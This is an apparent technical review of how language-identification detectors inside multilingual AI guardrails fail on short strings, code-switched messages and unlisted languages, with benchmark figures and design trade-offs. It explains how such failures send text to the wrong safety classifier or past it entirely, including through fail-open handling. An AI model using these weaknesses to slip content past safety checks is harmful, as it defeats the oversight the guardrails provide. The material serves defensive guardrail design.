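# Language-identification failures in multilingual guardrails: short strings, code-switching and uncommon languages

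## How guardrails use language detection, and how detectors work

Language identification means naming the language of a text. A program that does this, called a detector, takes a string and returns a label such as "Spanish", usually with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Search engines, translation services and people who assemble text collections from the web all rely on detectors. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) also lists content moderation as a use. Guardrails do this kind of work for language models. They are software outside the model that checks its inputs or outputs and can block or change them.

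A customer types "¿A qué hora abre la farmacia mañana?" (what time does the pharmacy open tomorrow?) into a pharmacy chain's chat assistant. The guardrail first passes the text to a language detector, which returns, say, "Spanish, 0.98". Spanish is one of the two languages the chain serves, so the guardrail accepts the message and runs its Spanish safety classifier, the component that judges whether a text is harmful. The classifier finds nothing wrong. The language model then receives the question with an instruction to reply in Spanish, and the system logs the conversation as Spanish. These four decisions (accepting the message, choosing the classifier, setting the reply language and labeling the log) all depend on the detector's answer, which takes perhaps a millisecond to produce and which no later step checks.

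### Four jobs for one label

If the detector had returned "Galician" instead, the mistake would not be surprising, because Galician is close to Spanish and the text is only seven words long. The consequences would depend on how the guardrail uses the label.

The chain accepts only text labelled English or Spanish, typically because the safety classifier that runs next works only in those languages. If the label is "Galician", the chain refuses the customer's question about opening hours. The opposite error is less noticeable. Text in an unlisted language is labelled "Spanish" and passes to the classifier, which may never have been trained on that language.

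In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) used the language detector langid.py to remove stray English lines from web text in other languages. They dropped short lines that it labelled English and longer lines that it scored above 0.7 for English. The filter removed too many genuine lines in Scottish Gaelic, Irish Gaelic, Nigerian Pidgin, Southern Sotho and Shona, so they switched it off for those five languages. The errors in Nigerian Pidgin are unsurprising because it takes most of its vocabulary from English, but that explanation doesn't apply to Shona and Southern Sotho, which are Bantu languages.

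A router uses the language label to choose which safety classifier checks the text or which language a translator translates from. *Identifying Open Challenges in Language Identification* (van der Goot, 2025) includes the need to "decide which model to use" among the ordinary purposes of language identification. The project page for *lingua*, another detector, on GitHub gives the example of sending e-mails to the customer service department for the right region. Someone who receives a misrouted e-mail can notice the mistake, but misrouting inside a guardrail, which means sending a text to the wrong check or to none, leaves no such sign. A Spanish classifier will return a score for Galician text, and even for Somali, and the score alone doesn't show that the text was in the wrong language. A translator given the wrong source language can leave words untranslated or mistranslate them, and the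 classifier then judges that output instead of what the user wrote.

Mistakes matter less where the label only sets the language of the reply, because the safety check has already run by then. A customer who gets an answer in Galician by mistake can probably understand it and ask again. Mistakes are more serious when the reply is itself a safety measure, such as a warning about a dose, which is of little use in a language the reader does not know.

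Last, a monitor only writes the label to a log. A wrong label cannot block or release a message, but it makes the log's language totals inaccurate. When a detector has no label for a language, the log counts messages in that language under other languages, and an operator who uses the log to decide which classifier to build next will see no demand for one in that language.

### Comparing letter sequences

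Most detectors in guardrails count or average features of letter sequences and words, and run in microseconds to milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The basic feature is the character n-gram, a run of n neighbouring characters. The word "farmacia" contains six trigrams: far, arm, rma, mac, aci and cia. Languages differ in how often they use each n-gram. The trigram "the", for example, is common in English and rare in Spanish, and a program can detect that difference without a dictionary or any grammar.

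William Cavnar and John Trenkle published an early version of the idea in 1994, and the program TextCat implements it. According to van der Goot, TextCat stores a ranked list of each language's 400 most frequent n-grams, which are one to five characters long. It makes the same kind of list for the incoming text, measures how far that ranking differs from each language's, and returns the language with the smallest distance.

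The detectors langdetect and langid.py replace the rankings with probabilities, using a method called naive Bayes. During training, the program counts n-grams in sample texts and estimates, for every language ℓ and every n-gram g, how likely g is to turn up in ℓ. Given a new text x, it counts the n-grams in it, looks up their probabilities in each language, multiplies them together, and divides by the total over all languages so that the results add up to 1:

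$$P(\ell \mid x)=\frac{P(\ell)\prod_{g}P(g\mid \ell)^{c_g}}{\sum_{m\in L}P(m)\prod_{g}P(g\mid m)^{c_g}}$$

Here c_g is the number of times g occurs in the text, P(ℓ) is the probability of language ℓ before the detector processes any text, and L is the label set, the fixed list of languages the detector can return. The detector returns the language with the highest value.

The program multiplies together the evidence from each n-gram. If a trigram is four times as common in Spanish as in Portuguese, one occurrence multiplies the odds for Spanish over Portuguese by four, and three such trigrams multiply them by 64. A paragraph supplies hundreds of these factors and a greeting only a handful, which is the main reason short strings are hard to identify. The method is called "naive" because it treats the n-grams as independent evidence, even though neighboring ones overlap, as "far" and "arm"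 share two letters. The program therefore counts much of the same evidence twice, so its scores can easily get close to 1.

Lui and Baldwin (2012) report that langdetect uses character n-grams from Wikipedia without selecting among them. Their own program, langid.py, uses sequences of one to four bytes (the units in which a computer stores characters) and keeps only those that help identify the language but not the kind of document. A sequence that mostly indicates software documentation doesn't reliably indicate a language, even if it is common in that documentation.

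PyPI's *langdetect* page shows the package's output for "Otec matka syn" (father, mother, son) as Slovak 0.57, Polish 0.29 and Czech 0.13. All three words are valid in both Slovak and Czech, yet Czech ranks below Polish, which has no word "otec". According to the page, short or ambiguous text can also give a different result on each run unless the programmer fixes the random seed. One cause is the small amount the program adds to every probability so that an n-gram missing from a language's training text doesn't reduce that language's whole product to zero. Debian's copy of the code, *detector.py*, sets the parameter behind this amount to 0.5 with a "width" of 0.05, which the comments in a Rust version on Docs.rs explain as random variation. A guardrail that uses langdetect without a fixed seed can therefore block a message and later admit an identical one.

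Detectors can also fail on long text. Lui and Baldwin measured an accuracy of 0.114 for langdetect, against 0.934 for langid.py, on almost 20,000 biomedical documents that averaged about 290,000 bytes each and were full of markup. langdetect labelled most of the documents Polish. Lui and Baldwin suspected its early-stopping rule, combined with peculiarities of the collection, but did not establish the cause.

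Character n-gram detection is an old design, but Apache Tika's *Language Detection*, the manual of a widely used text-extraction toolkit, recommends it for new deployments. The recommended detector first removes web and e-mail addresses, because they would add letter sequences that don't belong to any particular language.

### fastText: averaging vectors

The other common lightweight design is fastText, a general text classifier that Facebook's research group built for speed. *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) reports that fastText could sort half a million sentences among 312,000 classes in under a minute. For language identification, the classes are languages and the features are words and character n-grams (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026, *OpenLID-v3*).

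Training gives every feature a vector, a short list of numbers. To label a text, the program looks up the vectors a₁ to a_N of its N features and averages them into one vector h for the whole text. A linear layer, which is a table of weights B, turns h into one score z for each of the K languages in the label set. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

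$$h=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i,\qquad z=Bh,\qquad p_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}}$$

Joulin and colleagues write the classifier as f(BAx), where x records which features the text contains, A is the table of feature vectors, B converts the combined vector into a score for each language, and f is softmax, which converts the scores into probabilities. For example, if three languages score 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

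Softmax never changes the order of the candidates. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) points out that a program could find the winner by comparing the raw scores, and that softmax is there to provide a smooth function for training. In that sense, the number that a guardrail later uses as a confidence score is a by-product of the training method.

Each vector has the same weight in the average, wherever its feature appears in the sentence, so a text that is half Spanish and half English gets a vector somewhere between those typical of the two languages. In a two-word message, a single brand name can change the average substantially.

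Computing every score takes time when there are many labels, so fastText offers a faster method called hierarchical softmax. It arranges the labels as the leaves of a binary tree and multiplies the probabilities along the path to each leaf. With 176 languages, a typical path has seven or eight branchings. fastText's own 176-language detector, lid.176, uses this method, while Meta's later lid218e uses plain softmax, according to Hugging Face's *fastText lid218e* page. In both cases, the probabilities add up to 1 over the listed languages.

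A transformer detector starts from a neural network already trained on large amounts of text in many languages. The network processes each piece of a word in the context of the others, whereas fastText looks up the same vector for a feature whatever surrounds it. A final layer then scores the label set much as before. The detector's weak spot is its vocabulary of word pieces. Van der Goot notes that if a script is missing from the vocabulary altogether, the network gets only unknown characters and identification becomes impossible. Transformer detectors are also slow. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues timed several detectors on one Apple laptop chip, and their figures work out at about 23 microseconds a sentence for CLD2 (an n-gram detector from Google), about 76 microseconds for OpenLID-v2 (a fastText model) and 15 milliseconds for AfroLID (a transformer for African languages). They expect AfroLID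 to run much faster on graphics hardware, which such networks are meant for.

| Detector | Design | Languages | Count from |
|---|---|---|---|
| langdetect | Naive Bayes, character n-grams | 55 | PyPI |
| langid.py | Naive Bayes, byte n-grams | 97 | Lui and Baldwin |
| CLD2 | Naive Bayes | 158 | Ortiz Suarez and colleagues |
| CLD3 | Neural network over n-grams | 99 | Ortiz Suarez and colleagues |
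| Franc | Trigram frequencies | 414 | Ortiz Suarez and colleagues |
| lid218e | fastText | 218 | Hugging Face |
| OpenLID-v3 | fastText | 194, plus "not a language" | Fedorova and colleagues |
| GlotLID v3 | fastText | 1,868 | Ortiz Suarez and colleagues |
| AfroLID | Transformer | 517 | Ortiz Suarez and colleagues |

Published counts of the languages a detector supports do not always agree. Ojo and colleagues list langdetect with 24 languages, while the package page lists 55. Anyone who relies on a detector for a particular language should check the label set of the installed version. Maintenance is also worth checking. The developers of dateparser, a date-parsing library, removed fastText support because the fastText library is archived and no longer maintained, according to the documentation page *Custom language detection*.

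### A closed list of answers

Both formulas divide by a sum over the label set, so the probabilities of the listed languages add up to 1 whatever the text is. One of them therefore ranks first even when the text is in an unlisted language or in no language at all.

The confidence score may not reveal that a text is in an unlisted language. Suppose such a text fits all three candidates badly and scores −4, −5 and −6 instead of the earlier 2, 1 and 0. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so it returns the same 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The top value means only that the first language fits better than the others on the list, even if it fits badly.

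Fedorova and colleagues found examples of this in HPLT 3.0, a large web collection for training language models. The detector used to label it, OpenLID-v2, had a label for Serbian in Cyrillic script but none for Serbian in Latin script, which is also widely used. It labelled Latin-script Serbian as Bosnian or Croatian, and on manual inspection half of the collection's "Bosnian" text turned out to be Serbian. The detector also had to choose a language label for computer code, garbled characters and unlisted languages, and it labelled much of this material Ligurian, a regional language of north-western Italy. The researchers call such a label a "trash bin". Their new version, OpenLID-v3, has an extra label for text that is not language, which helps with code and garbled characters, but languages missing from the list still have no label of their own.

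A longer label set creates a different problem by giving the detector more wrong languages to choose from. An earlier study reported 0.90 accuracy for TextCat on Twitter messages in five European languages. Lui and Baldwin got 0.654 with TextCat on the same messages, and found that the gap arose because the earlier study had restricted the program to those five languages. Such a restriction can help a lot when an operator knows that all users write in five languages. It would be a poor choice for a gate, because every text in a sixth language would be labeled as one of the approved five.

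Guardrails usually handle doubtful answers with a confidence threshold, a score below which they ignore the detector's answer. "Otec matka syn" would be labelled Slovak at a threshold of 0.5 but would get no label at 0.6. Raising the threshold removes correct labels as well as wrong ones, and the best setting differs between detectors. The HPLT team used 0.5 to keep out languages outside the detector's list, but some labels could still fill up with text in those languages. When Fedorova and colleagues tried the same threshold on two detectors, results improved slightly for OpenLID-v3 and worsened slightly for GlotLID.

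Some detectors have a built-in probability threshold. In langdetect it is 0.1, and the code also defines an "unknown" label. This threshold rarely matters, because all languages fall below it only when the probability is spread over more than ten of the 55 that langdetect supports. Operators who want to filter out doubtful labels need to set a higher threshold themselves.

Guardrail designers must also decide what happens to text without a label. A guardrail that fails open lets text through when a check returns an error or no answer, and one that fails closed blocks it. Failing closed turns away ordinary customers whose messages are too short, or whose language is too uncommon, for a confident label. Failing open serves these customers, but it also lets through harmful text whose language the detector cannot identify, without the check that depended on the label.

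Sometimes nobody deliberately decides how a guardrail should handle text labelled "unknown". A gate that allows only listed languages will block the text, while a gate that blocks only listed languages will let it through. In a router, the outcome depends on whether and how the programmer handled labels that have no classifier. A wrong label that clears the confidence threshold bypasses any handling of "unknown", because the guardrail processes it like a correct label.

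## Short strings: how error grows as text shrinks

The question "¿A qué hora abre la farmacia mañana?" gives a detector about thirty trigrams, counting those that contain a space. A customer who types only "farmacia" gives it six. A simplified model shows how much less accurate the detector is with the shorter text.

Suppose the detector has to choose between just two languages, Spanish and Portuguese, and starts with no preference. For each n-gram g it computes the logarithm of P(g | Spanish) / P(g | Portuguese), which is positive when the n-gram favours Spanish and negative when it favours Portuguese. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities in the naive Bayes formula, so the detector answers "Spanish" when the sum is above zero. In Spanish text the values have a mean d and a standard deviation s. If the n-grams are independent, the sum of n of them has mean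 nd and standard deviation s√n, and for all but the smallest n it roughly follows a normal distribution. The detector gets a Spanish text wrong when the sum falls below zero:

$$P(\text{error})\approx\Phi\left(\frac{0-nd}{s\sqrt{n}}\right)=\Phi\left(-\frac{d\sqrt{n}}{s}\right)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The average evidence grows in proportion to n, while its random variation grows only with the square root of n.

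For example, if d = 0.3 and s = 1, an n-gram typically multiplies the odds for the right language by about 1.35.

| N-grams | Text with that many trigrams | Mean of the sum | Standard deviation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One word of 6 letters | 1.2 | 2 | 27% |
| 25 | 27 characters | 7.5 | 5 | 7% |
| 100 | 102 characters | 30 | 10 | 0.1% |

Closely related languages have a smaller d because they use most n-grams about equally often. If d is halved, the detector needs four times as much text for the same accuracy. With d = 0.15, the error is still 23% at 25 n-grams and 7% at 100.

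These figures are too optimistic because they assume the n-grams are independent, while neighbouring trigrams overlap. If the overlap triples the variance of the sum, 25 n-grams provide about as much evidence as eight independent ones, and the error rises from 7% to 19%. At 100 n-grams it rises from 0.1% to 4%. Repeated words have a similar effect, since a product name that occurs five times in a message provides hardly more evidence than a single occurrence.

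### Words that fit several languages

The formula also treats a text as a random sample of one language, but a message of one or two words often isn't. "Farmacia" is a correct word in Spanish, Galician and Italian, and it could also be Portuguese "farmácia" or Catalan "farmàcia" if the customer left out the accent. More training won't let a detector identify the language from this word alone. It can only favour the language in which the word is most common.

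The documentation of Lingua, a detector designed with short text in mind, gives the example of "prologue", which is both an English and a French word. "Paracetamol" is spelled the same in English, Spanish, Dutch and Polish, and is a likely one-word query to a pharmacy's assistant. For words like these, d is close to zero, and a detector choosing between two languages does little better than chance.

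Names and brands can mislead a language detector because their letters may point to the wrong language. Toftrup, Sørensen and colleagues (2021), in *A reproduction of Apple’s bi-directional LSTM models for language identification*, suspected that this affected film subtitles. Most of the films in their collection were in English, so a Danish or Italian subtitle may contain a name like Jane, which might lead a detector to label it English. The other words in a paragraph would outweigh the name, but it may make up nearly half of a ten-character string.

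Numbers make a string longer without adding evidence of its language. "500 mg" has six characters but only two letters, and some detectors return an error when a string has no letters. Missing accents remove evidence too, even from longer messages. In *What Language is This?*, Meister, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) name French and Vietnamese as languages in which dropped accents change the n-gram counts enough to lower a detector's accuracy and its calibration (how well its confidence scores match how often it is right).

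### Words, word pairs and sentences

Lingua's developer measured the effect of length directly. For each of 75 languages the test has 1,000 single words of at least five characters, 1,000 word pairs of at least ten characters and 1,000 sentences. The training text came from news sites and the test text from other websites, both in a collection at Leipzig University. The Lingua page prints the results for German as an example:

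| German test | Average length | Accuracy | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single words | 9 characters | 74.2% | 42 languages |
| Word pairs | 18 characters | 93.9% | 22 languages |
| Sentences | 111 characters | 99.7% | 2 languages |

Adding a second word removes about three quarters of the errors. The wrong labels are also less predictable for single words. Dutch, Danish and English, all related to German, are the most common wrong labels, but together they account for only about a quarter of the mistakes. Some German words were labelled Yoruba, Sotho or Tsonga. A guardrail designer who prepares only for confusion between related languages would miss many of these errors.

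The two-language formula does not fit these results closely. Starting from 26% error on single words, it predicts about 18% for strings twice as long, but Lingua's error was only 6%. One likely reason is that a single word leaves dozens of languages possible, and a second word rules out most of them at once. From word pairs to sentences, the formula instead underestimates the error. It predicts less than one mistake in 10,000 sentences, but Lingua made three in 1,000, so some mistakes evidently have causes that more text does not remove.

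*Improved Text Language Identification for the South African Languages* (2017) shows a similar pattern. Its baseline classifier's error rate fell from 7.0% on 15-character strings to 0.1% on 100-character strings, which is still over ten times what the formula would give at that length.

Lingua's page also compares the library with langdetect, langid.py, CLD2, CLD3 and Simplemma, and claims that all of these except langdetect do poorly on very short text. This is a developer's comparison of his own product, and the test skips any language that a rival does not support, which favours detectors with short label sets. The page's explanation is that most libraries use only trigrams, whereas Lingua uses n-grams of one to five characters. (langid.py is an exception.) "Farmacia" has six trigrams but 30 n-grams of one to five characters. The 30 overlap heavily, so they provide much less than five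 times the evidence, but the longer ones are often more distinctive.

An operator can lose this advantage by turning on Lingua's "low accuracy mode", which loads only a small part of its language data. Stahl writes in *lingua-language-detector-2.2.0 metadata and description* that accuracy then drops significantly for texts of fewer than 120 characters and stays mostly the same for longer ones. In his timings, the mode cut the time per text from about 94 to about 52 microseconds. That saving hardly matters when the language model behind the detector takes seconds to answer.

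### Ten characters at a time

A phone keyboard must identify the language after a few keystrokes to load the right spelling dictionary. In 2019 Apple's *Language identification from very short strings* described a bidirectional LSTM for this purpose, a neural network that processes a string one character at a time, in both directions, and carries information from each character to the next. This lets it learn how neighbouring letters depend on one another. Apple named the independence assumption of n-gram methods as a weakness.

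Apple tested the network on 20 languages in Latin script with strings of ten characters (one or two words), and on Chinese and Japanese with strings of five. Error rates were 15% to 60% lower than with its earlier detectors, depending on the language. These reductions are relative, so a 60% reduction would turn an error rate of 20% into 8%. The post gives no overall accuracy, shows results for only nine of the 20 Latin-script languages and relies on private data.

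Toftrup and colleagues rebuilt the network two years later and tested it on public data. Apple had not named the other 11 languages, so they picked their own, including close relatives such as Danish and Norwegian. They used strings of ten characters from film subtitles and from Universal Dependencies, a collection that they used for prose. For comparison they ran langid.py and fastText, and restricted both to the same 20 languages. They also trained a new fastText model on the same data as the network. The figures are percentages of strings for which the correct language came first, or was among the first three:

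| Detector | Prose, first | Prose, first three | Subtitles, first | Subtitles, first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 86.9 | 96.1 | 91.4 | 98.1 |
| fastText, retrained | 77.9 | 90.6 | 84.1 | 95.1 |
| fastText, as released | 70.5 | 85.8 | 67.7 | 84.2 |
| langid.py | 61.7 | 82.8 | 53.5 | 76.3 |

The off-the-shelf lightweight detectors were wrong on 30% to 47% of these strings, even with only 20 possible labels. Retraining fastText on subtitles raised its accuracy on them by 16 points, so part of that error comes from unfamiliar text rather than length. The retrained model is the fairest comparison for the LSTM, which beat it by nine points on prose and seven on subtitles.

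Most of the network's remaining errors were between related languages. On prose, it identified 93% of the Turkish and Hungarian strings but only 68% of the Danish and 67% of the Norwegian ones. It labelled 15% of the Danish strings Norwegian and 17% of the Norwegian strings Danish. Toftrup and colleagues reported accuracy 17 points lower than Apple's for Spanish and 7 points higher for German, and attributed the gaps to different training data and chance.

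Later research has mostly moved towards longer label sets and, where speed allows, transformer detectors, which Apple had passed over in 2019 because of the computation they required. Meister and colleagues instead built UniLID, a lightweight method that finds the most probable way to split a text into word pieces under each language's frequencies and then compares the languages. They report accuracy by text length on Wikipedia paragraphs in 235 languages. fastText got 90.7% at 101 to 150 characters, 94.6% at 201 to 300, 96.0% at 301 to 500 and 96.3% above 1,000. UniLID's lead was largest in the shortest group, where it got 93.0%. Extra text made little difference to either detector beyond about 300 characters. Even the shortest group's texts are about three times as long as the question about the pharmacy's opening hours.

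In a second test, Meister and colleagues ran the same two Wikipedia-trained detectors on about 12 million mostly short sentences from Tatoeba, a collection built by volunteers. They measured macro F1, which combines the share of a language's texts that a detector finds with the share of its labels for that language that are correct, then averages over languages. fastText scored 0.160 and UniLID 0.420, compared with 0.849 and 0.866 on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Length is only part of the reason for the drop, because Tatoeba's sentences are also informal, vary in spelling and cover more languages.

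Tweets are probably closer to what people type into a chat assistant. Ojo and colleagues tested eight detectors on about 17,000 of them, and also scored each detector on only the languages it supports. By that measure, langdetect's F1 fell from 99.7 out of 100 on professionally translated sentences to 75.7 on tweets, and GlotLID's fell from 95.7 to 71.8. The best score on tweets was 77.4, from langid.py, which dates from 2012. It chooses among far fewer languages than GlotLID, which may have helped, but CLD3 chooses among about as few and scored only 64.4. Slang, abbreviations and mixed languages also affect these results, so we can't tell from them how much of the drop comes from length.

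### Why a high score can still be wrong

Detectors often give high scores to wrong answers on short strings, so a guardrail can't rely on low scores to catch these errors. One reason is that n-grams overlap, which can lead a naive Bayes detector to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose the letters of a word favour Spanish by odds of 3 to 1, a probability of 0.75. A detector that in effect counts this evidence three times calculates odds of 27 to 1, or a probability of 0.96. This exaggeration does little harm on a long text, where the answer is usually right anyway, but on a single word it gives an answer that is wrong one time in four a score high enough to clear most thresholds.

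Names cause confident errors for another reason. "Jane" fits English very well, but the detector has no way to determine whether the person who typed it is writing in English.

Lingua can return a score of exactly 1.0 on very little evidence. Before counting n-grams, it checks for alphabets and letters that only one language on its list uses, and if these identify the language, it returns 1.0. This usually makes sense for Greek or Thai text. But if a customer writing in English is asked for a surname and replies with one that contains such a letter, the reply could also score 1.0 for the language that uses that letter.

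### A smaller label set

The simplest remedy is to remove languages that users are unlikely to write in. Stahl advises against building a Lingua detector from all 75 languages in most cases, and TextCat did much better on tweets when it had only five languages to choose from. On longer text the gain can be small. When Meister and colleagues fitted versions of UniLID to about 80 languages instead of the full 1,940 labels, F1 rose from 0.972 to 0.974 on one test set, from 0.986 to 0.995 on a second and from 0.991 to 0.997 on a third. They did not repeat this comparison on single words, but the German results suggest that the gain would be larger there, because the mistakes were spread over 42 languages.

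Removing a language from the detector's list also makes the detector more confident in a wrong label when someone writes in that language. In the earlier example, the three softmax probabilities were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first language is correct and the operator removes it, the second language's probability rises from 0.24 to 0.73, so the wrong label would pass a threshold of 0.5 or 0.7.

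Merging the labels of related languages avoids this problem. On 15-character strings, the South African classifier named the exact language correctly 93.0% of the time and the language family 99.2% of the time. If one safety classifier handles a whole family well, the router only has to identify the family, and confusing Zulu with Xhosa does no damage. The same would apply to Danish and Norwegian. This works only if someone has tested the safety classifier on each language in the group.

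### The customer's earlier messages

"No" is a complete message in English, Spanish and Italian, so a detector can't reliably identify the language from those two letters alone. If the customer has already written three sentences in Spanish, Spanish is the likely answer. In the naive Bayes formula, this information belongs in the starting probability P(ℓ), but UniLID, for example, gives every language the same starting probability.

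Suppose that, in the two-language model, the earlier messages make Spanish 95% likely, which adds log 19, or about 2.94, to the evidence for Spanish. With four n-grams, the error on a new Spanish message falls from 27% to 2%, but if the customer has switched to Portuguese, the detector gets the new message wrong 81% of the time. The error on Portuguese drops to 18% at 25 n-grams and 0.3% at 100, as the evidence from the text outweighs the history.

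If one message in 20 really does switch language, the overall error at four n-grams is about 6%. Repeating the previous label would be wrong 5% of the time, so in this example the letters of a very short message don't help. At 25 n-grams, combining the text with the history gives an error of under 3%, lower than either gives alone.

When a guardrail uses conversation history to identify a message's language, its errors fall mainly on people who change language, and it sends their messages to the wrong classifier. A low average error is therefore not enough. The user also supplies the history, so the guardrail should not treat it as independent evidence. It is hard to say how well the method works in practice, because Lingua's, Apple's and Toftrup's tests all used strings with no surrounding conversation.

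### Refusing to guess

The remaining option is for the detector to give no label below a minimum length. In the two-language model, keeping error to at most 1% requires about 60 n-grams, or 62 characters. That rule would leave the question about opening hours without a label, although its accents and "ñ" make it fairly easy to identify. A minimum of two words is more practical and, going by Lingua's German results, would avoid most of the errors on single words. Operators should measure length in letters, after removing numbers and web addresses.

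A threshold on the evidence adapts to the text better than a fixed minimum length does. Lingua can require a minimum distance between the probabilities of the candidate languages, and it returns no answer when they are too close. But the distance grows with the length of the text, so a strict setting rejects most short phrases. In Lingua's own example, with four candidate languages, the detector correctly identifies "languages are awesome" as English with a score of 0.93, but returns nothing when the minimum distance is set to 0.9.

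No single minimum length suits every script. Apple used five characters for Chinese and Japanese and ten for Latin script, because each amounts to one or two words. It also identified the script first, which takes little computation and relies on character codes, and trained a separate network for each script. A guardrail can also identify the script first, then apply a minimum length only to scripts that several languages on its list share. For example, one word may then be enough to label Greek text but not text in Latin letters.

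## Mixed-language text: the DIVERS-Bench tests

Suppose the pharmacy chain adds a Hindi safety classifier, and a customer types "Please tell me which branch is open kal subah tak". The last three words are Hindi for "until tomorrow morning", written in Latin letters. A detector that returns a single label can't describe this message correctly. Using two or more languages in one conversation or sentence is called code-switching, and it is common in chat messages and on social media.

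Because fastText averages its features, a sentence's score is roughly the average of the scores its words would get separately. Let a word's margin be its English score minus its Hindi score, and suppose that each of the seven English words has a margin of +2 and each of the three Hindi words −2. If English and Hindi are the only candidates, softmax depends only on the average margin:

$$\bar m=\frac{7\times 2+3\times(-2)}{10}=0.8,\qquad P(\text{English})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.8}}\approx 0.69$$

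The detector returns "English, 0.69". An all-English sentence would have scored 0.88, so the Hindi has lowered the score, but the label gives no sign of it. A router then sends the whole message to the English classifier, which may not know the last three words. A guardrail that translates everything into English has the same problem, because it leaves a message labelled English untranslated. (NeMo Guardrails, covered later, judges the text without first naming its language.)

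With a confidence threshold of 0.75, the guardrail receives no language label, even though every word in the message clearly points to one of two languages. A message with two Hindi words out of ten would score 0.77 and pass. In *ILID*, Ingle and Mishra (2025) used a similar filter while building a collection of sentences in English and India's 22 official languages. They removed sentences that a fastText detector scored below 0.7, and they attribute the low scores to people mixing languages as they write.

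Real detectors consider many more languages, which makes the second language in a message harder to recover. If the example also includes Dutch, each English word might score 2 for English, 1.5 for Dutch and 0 for Hindi, while each Hindi word scores 2 for Hindi and 0 for the others. The averages are then 1.4 for English, 1.05 for Dutch and 0.6 for Hindi, which softmax turns into 0.46, 0.33 and 0.21. Dutch comes second, although the message contains no Dutch, because it resembles English, the language of most of the words.

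*MaskLID* (Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze, 2024) gives an example with 11 Turkish words followed by "falling in love at a coffee shop". The detector OpenLID ranked Turkish first, then three related languages (North Azerbaijani, Crimean Tatar and Turkmen), and put English fifteenth. With most of the Turkish words removed, OpenLID returned English with a score of 0.9999.

### Eight detectors on clean and informal text

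DIVERS-Bench, which Ojo and colleagues published in 2025, has one part for single-language text and another for mixed-language text. The single-language part draws on five sources: professional translations in 201 languages, a second set of translations into mostly uncommon languages, children's stories, sentences that volunteers read aloud for a speech collection, and tweets. Seven of the eight detectors tested appeared in earlier sections. The eighth, ConLID, is a fastText-based detector with an extra training step meant to make it more reliable on unfamiliar kinds of text.

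The table extends the earlier comparison of translations and tweets to all eight detectors. Scores are again F1 out of 100 on the languages each detector supports.

| Detector | Translations | Tweets | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franc | 82.9 | 30.5 | 52.4 |
| ConLID | 95.5 | 60.5 | 35.0 |
| CLD3 | 95.5 | 64.4 | 31.1 |
| OpenLID | 92.7 | 67.2 | 25.5 |
| langdetect | 99.7 | 75.7 | 24.0 |
| GlotLID | 95.7 | 71.8 | 23.9 |
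| fastText (lid.176) | 93.3 | 71.1 | 22.2 |
| langid.py | 91.4 | 77.4 | 14.0 |

Franc's score fell the most, followed by ConLID's, despite ConLID's extra training. The other three sources were mostly easier than tweets for detectors that supported the languages. For example, GlotLID scored 95.4 on the stories, 90.9 on the sentences for reading aloud and 87.1 on the second set of translations.

### The same benchmark on mixed text

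For the mixed part, Ojo and colleagues looked for existing collections with natural switches inside sentences, clear labels for the language pair and little machine-generated text. They filtered the candidates by hand and combined 11 collections into ten language pairs, nine of which include English. The test sets range from 112 Turkish–English sentences to 7,440 Hindi–English ones. They ran five of the eight detectors on these sentences and took the two highest-scoring labels from each. A full match means that the detector found both languages. The table gives the percentage of full matches for eight of the pairs:

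| Pair | OpenLID | GlotLID | langdetect | Franc | ConLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque–Spanish | 16.0 | 11.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Indonesian–English | 9.3 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| German–English | 4.3 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Turkish–English | 4.2 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chinese–English | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Malayalam–English | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Hindi–English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
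| Tamil–English | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

No detector scored above 2.3% on the other two pairs, which combine English with varieties of Arabic. The best result in the test was OpenLID's on Basque–Spanish, with 66 sentences out of 412. ConLID, which was among the best on translations, never reached 0.5%. Some detectors scored zero because they lack a label for one of the languages. langdetect, for instance, has no label for Basque, so it could not have found both languages in a Basque–Spanish sentence.

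Ojo and colleagues also report a "partial match" score of between 44 and 50 for every detector and pair. This score is the number of correct labels divided by the number of different languages in the true and predicted sets together. A detector that finds one of two languages and adds no wrong label gets 50, the maximum for a partial match, so these scores don't mean that the detectors found one language in about half of the sentences.

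On German–English and Turkish–English text, four of the five detectors returned the non-English language most often. On Tamil–English text all five returned English most often, and on Hindi–English text four did. A guardrail that routed messages by these labels would send many of the Tamil–English and Hindi–English messages to an English classifier.

### Returning several labels

One remedy is to let the detector return more than one language. Burchell, Birch and colleagues tried this in *Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think* (2024). They made OpenLID return every language with a probability above 0.3, which allows at most three languages because the probabilities add up to 1. OpenLID named exactly the right languages in 1.3% of the mixed Turkish–English sentences and 0.6% of the mixed Spanish–English ones. It returned no label for 12% of the mixed Spanish–English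 sentences, compared with 0.1% of professionally translated sentences. In the Turkish–English collection, where nearly every sentence is mixed, it detected Turkish in 95% of the sentences containing it, but English in only 3%.

They also trained a new detector, MultiLID, that replaces softmax with a separate score between 0 and 1 for each language:

$$p_j=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_j}}$$

These scores don't have to add up to 1, so a high score for Turkish no longer lowers the score for English. MultiLID got 6.2% of the mixed Turkish–English sentences exactly right and 15.3% of the Indonesian–English ones, where OpenLID got 0.6%. It did worse than OpenLID on single-language translations, getting 86% exactly right compared with 93%. Burchell and colleagues trained it only on single-language sentences because mixed training text is scarce for most language pairs.

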